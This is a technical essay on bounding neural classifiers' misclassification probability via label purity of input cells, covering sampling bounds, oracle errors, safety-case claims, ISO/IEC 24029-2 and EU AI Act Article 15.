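A better measure of distance could in principle remove the need for simulators and experiments. Ideally, the measure would be aligned with the labelling oracle, so that every input is closer to all inputs in its own class than to any input in another class. Ordinary distance lacks this property even for temperatures. A normal reading of 37.9 is much closer to a fever of 38.1 than to another normal reading of 36.5, so any ball around 37.9 that reaches 36.5 also contains fevers. A ball small enough to exclude them leaves most normal temperatures unchecked.

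An aligned distance measure would amount to a perfect classifier, since every input would have the same label as the nearest of a few labelled examples. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a perfect classifier yields an aligned measure, in which the distance between two inputs is 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they do not. This measure contains exactly the same information as the classifier.

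By the lemma, an aligned measure for photographs would already solve the classifier's task, so finding one first and using it to check an imperfect classifier is not a shortcut. Learning the measure from human judgements does not remove this difficulty. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all such measures based on neural networks are themselves vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

But the lemma concerns measures that are right about every input. When a formula gives the true label, an aligned measure is easy to define. For example, two temperatures are at distance 0 if they lie on the same side of 38.0. This also works for the states in Tiler's simulated world, because each state includes the shape of the sign. For photographs, an engineer can use a measure that is sometimes wrong if someone finds out how often it puts inputs with different true labels into the same region.

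## Measuring label purity and stating it in a safety argument

An engineer can measure how often an input's true label differs from the label of the cell it falls into. She fixes the cells and their labels, then draws new inputs at random from the operational profile, for example by picking recordings from the field. A labelling oracle gives each input's true label without seeing the cell's label, and she counts the inputs for which the two labels differ.

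In the fever example, the cell from 37.7 to 38.1 degrees has the label "normal". If a new patient's temperature is 38.05 degrees, the hospital's rule gives "fever", so the patient counts as one disagreement regardless of the classifier's output.

Q is the probability that the next input's true label differs from its cell's label, so the share of draws that disagree with their cell's label estimates Q. Both mixed cells and wrongly labelled cells produce disagreements. Suppose a cell with an operational probability of 0.002 contains only dogs but has the label "cat". About six of 3,000 draws will come from that cell, and all six will disagree. An equally probable mixed cell, split evenly between two classes, will produce about three disagreements.

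This test can produce evidence against purity, whereas a search for mixed cells in the data that determined the cell size cannot. In the example with 250 × 250 cells, if the cells are equally probable and the boundary splits 250 of them in half, Q is 0.002, and she should expect about six disagreements in 3,000 draws. If wrong labels account for the whole gap of 0.013 between the model's estimate and the classifier's test error, Q is at least 0.013, and she should expect at least 39 disagreements. If the classes are separated and every cell has the right label, she will find none.

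Dong and colleagues validated their model differently, using CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The model's estimate matched that of plain random sampling with 100,000 samples. They do not mention an oracle for these samples, and the labels probably came from nearby patients. Two methods that use the same labels can agree no matter how large Q is.

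### How many labels the test needs

If n independent draws produce no disagreements, the 95% upper bound on Q is the value at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − Q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives Q ≈ 3/n.

Each disagreement raises the bound:

| Disagreements | 95% upper bound on Q | Bound with 3,000 labels | Labels needed for 0.001 | Labels needed for 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
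| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.0010 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.0016 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.0021 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.0035 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The engineer has to choose n in advance. If she keeps drawing until the count looks good, the stated confidence is too high.

The inputs must also be new, because labelled examples that she used to choose the cell size or label the cells will agree with the cell labels more often than new inputs do. An ordinary training set is unsuitable too. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every class, regardless of how often each class occurs in use.

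Video needs particular care because successive frames are nearly identical. For an object detector, Dong and colleagues define an input as the frame in which an object first appears, so they can treat inputs as independent. By that definition, 3,000 draws mean 3,000 objects, whereas 3,000 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second would be 100 seconds of video and might show a handful of objects.

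If the oracle is wrong on a share η of inputs, the disagreement rate can differ from Q by up to η, so η has to be added to the bound. At least 0.15% of the test labels in MNIST are wrong, so labels of that quality cannot support a bound of 0.001, however many there are. Rechecking every disagreement removes false alarms, but it misses cases where the oracle and the cell's label are wrong in the same way. If the people who labelled the seeds mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, they will probably make the same mistake when they act as the oracle. To catch such mistakes, experts also need to recheck a random sample of the agreements.

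The test also requires every new input to fall into some cell. This is true when the cells divide up the whole input space. In Dong and colleagues' image experiments, however, the regions are balls around collected photographs, and a new photograph will rarely fall inside any of them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the list of balls can introduce bias.

Assigning each new photograph to its nearest seed instead would make Q far too high for a reliability estimate. Park and colleagues found that this rule had error rates of 21% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, which are in effect values of Q.

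### Adding the bound to the model's estimate

The true pmi (probability of misclassification per input) is at most the model's value plus Q. Both numbers are uncertain, so the engineer needs an upper bound on each. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%, even if the two errors are related. The sum of the bounds is therefore an upper bound on the true pmi with at least 95% confidence.

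For the example with 250 × 250 cells, Dong and colleagues report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0049. (The figures they list as variances must be standard deviations, since their own formula would otherwise give 0.0088.) With no disagreements, the 97.5% bound on Q is 3.7/n:

| Labels, with no disagreements | Model's bound | Bound on Q | Bound on pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0012 | 0.0061 |
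| 30,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |

The engineer can split the allowed chance of error unequally and give Q the larger share, because more confidence in Q requires more labels, while more confidence in the model's value requires only more computing time. If the engineer allows a 0.5% chance of error for the model and 4.5% for Q, the model's bound barely changes, and the bound on Q with 3,000 labels falls from 0.0012 to 0.0010.

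These totals still depend on the model's other assumptions, such as the estimated operational profile and an even spread of inputs within each cell. The engineer can measure the same error without these two assumptions or an oracle by running the classifier on a large random sample of unlabelled field recordings and counting the outputs that differ from their cell's label.

### Why not test the classifier directly?

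The engineer could instead use the same labelled inputs to test the classifier directly. If she finds no errors on 30,000 labelled inputs, she can bound pmi itself at 0.0001, whereas 30,000 labels without a disagreement bound only Q, to which she must still add the model's estimate. For a single classifier, the direct test therefore gives a tighter bound without needing cells, and the cell model no longer has the advantage of requiring fewer labels.

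The best reply is that Q depends on the task, the profile and the cells, but not on the classifier. Dong and colleagues expect developers to retrain a classifier several times before it is reliable enough. The bound on Q holds for every version, and developers only need to measure the error again for each new one, which takes computing time.

Developers can also reuse an ordinary labelled test set, within limits. If they plan up to 20 attempts and learn only whether each version passed, they can divide the 5% chance of error among the attempts. This doubles the number of labels needed for a bound of 0.0001, from 30,000 to 60,000. If they study the failures and train on them, a later pass on the same inputs is weak evidence, so they would need new labels for each attempt, or 600,000 for 20 attempts. The bound on Q, by contrast, still holds even if developers train the next classifier on the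 inputs used to establish it.

Reuse requires the operational profile to stay the same. If the fever cell has an impurity of 0.25 and receives 2% of readings, it adds 0.005 to Q. During a flu outbreak it might receive 10% of readings and add 0.025. This restriction is serious because a change in the inputs is a common reason for retraining.

The cells and their labels must stay fixed too. If the engineer changes the cells for a reason unrelated to the disagreements, she can compare the same true labels with the new cell labels and count the disagreements again. But if she corrects a cell's label because of a disagreement, she needs new draws to show that Q has fallen.

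Cells that get their label from the classifier's own vote lose the advantage, because retraining can change the vote. When the output is constant in such a cell, every disagreement is also an error by the classifier, so the purity test is a direct test of the classifier. Most cells in the 250 × 250 example are of this kind. The engineer could freeze the first classifier's votes and use them as fixed labels for later versions, but any cells the first classifier got wrong would keep adding to Q.

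Even with fixed labels, the bound on the network's pmi can never be lower than the bound for a table of the cell labels. The table is itself a classifier whose pmi is exactly Q, and the network's bound is the bound on Q plus a measured error. In the example, with 3,000 labels and no disagreements, the table of 62,500 labels would have a pmi of at most 0.0012, compared with 0.0061 for the network, so an engineer with those results should use the table.

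The purity test is therefore most useful when the table cannot replace the network. This might be because the cells depend on facts that are available during testing but not during operation, such as the state of a simulator, or because the table is too large or too slow for the device.

### Where purity belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a documented justification that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulation requires one for nuclear energy. In Dong and colleagues' notation, a claim is supported by an argument from narrower claims, and the narrowest claims are supported by evidence. Any assumption an argument depends on becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification.

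Their template starts from the claim that the whole system, such as the underwater robot, is acceptably safe. They replace this vague claim with the claim that the robot meets all its safety requirements, and add a side-claim that meeting them makes it safe enough. Fault-tree analysis, which traces how failures of parts combine to make the system fail, then helps set a target for each part. The object detector has to classify objects, locate them, detect them in time and track them. For classification, the claim is that pmi is below the target with a stated confidence.

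Dong and colleagues support that claim by arguing that each of their model's four steps is sound: dividing the input space, estimating the profile, estimating each cell's error, and adding up the results. They present all the model's assumptions as side-claims that engineers must justify for each application. The first step depends on the true label being stable within some distance r and on existing data being enough to estimate r. The third step depends on each cell having one true label and on the classifier beating random guessing in every cell.

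This makes the assumptions visible to a reviewer, which is a strength of the template. But a side-claim that every cell has a single true label is either true or false, and the bound on pmi has no term for it, so a reviewer who suspects that a few cells are mixed can only accept the bound unchanged or reject it. If the side-claim instead limits Q, a small amount of impurity raises the bound slightly.

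### One overstated claim as two

Suppose a safety case contains the claim "the classifier is correct throughout the cell" for the cell from 37.7 to 38.1 degrees, and cites a verifier's proof. The claim combines two others:

- Constancy: the classifier outputs "normal" for every temperature in the cell.
- Purity: every temperature in the cell is normal.

The proof supports the constancy claim. Writing down the purity claim lets anyone who knows the hospital's rule see that it is false.

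For most tasks there is no such rule to consult, and sampling can't establish the purity of a single small cell. With 250 × 250 cells, 3,000 draws put an average of 0.05 inputs in each. The engineer should therefore make the purity claim about all the cells together:

| | Constancy | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least 99.8% of inputs in use fall in cells where the classifier always outputs the cell's label | At most 0.1% of inputs in use have a true label different from their cell's label |
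| Evidence | A verifier's proof for each of those cells, and a count of how many unlabelled field recordings fall in them | A count of disagreements among new, independently drawn inputs with true labels from an oracle |
| What would defeat it | A counterexample in a verified cell, a proof that covers only part of a cell, or any change to the network after the proof | A change in the profile, the cells or their labels, related or previously used draws, or undetected errors by the oracle |

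If both claims hold, pmi is at most 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.3%. The case needs no separate claim that the seeds have the right labels, because Q includes wrongly labelled cells.

Dong and colleagues count only misclassifications that affect safety, and the purity claim can be narrowed in the same way. Suppose the only dangerous error is outputting "green" for a red light. If the red light falls in a cell labelled "red", the measured error already includes that output, so the purity claim needs to cover only red lights in cells labelled "green".

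A safety case can also specify how engineers will check the purity claim after the system enters service. Dong and colleagues favour dynamic assurance cases, which engineers update as operational data arrive. If an oracle labels ten random inputs a day, it will label 3,650 in a year. If Q is 0.001 or less, the chance of eight or more disagreements in that year is at most about 3%, so eight would be a reasonable threshold for reopening the case.

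### Standards and law

Current standards and law also separate accuracy from robustness. The international standard on proofs of robustness is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. A stability test relies on prior information about the expected output, and ISO/IEC consider it well suited to domains "where the expected answer is known to be similar". Engineers therefore need to know the label purity before they use the test, because the test does not measure it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and how it was measured. Separate paragraphs require resilience to errors and faults, and protection against attacks such as adversarial examples. A proof of constant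 output might help to meet the resilience and protection requirements, but it does not provide the accuracy figure. Amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. It will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendments also allow the Commission to limit the requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.
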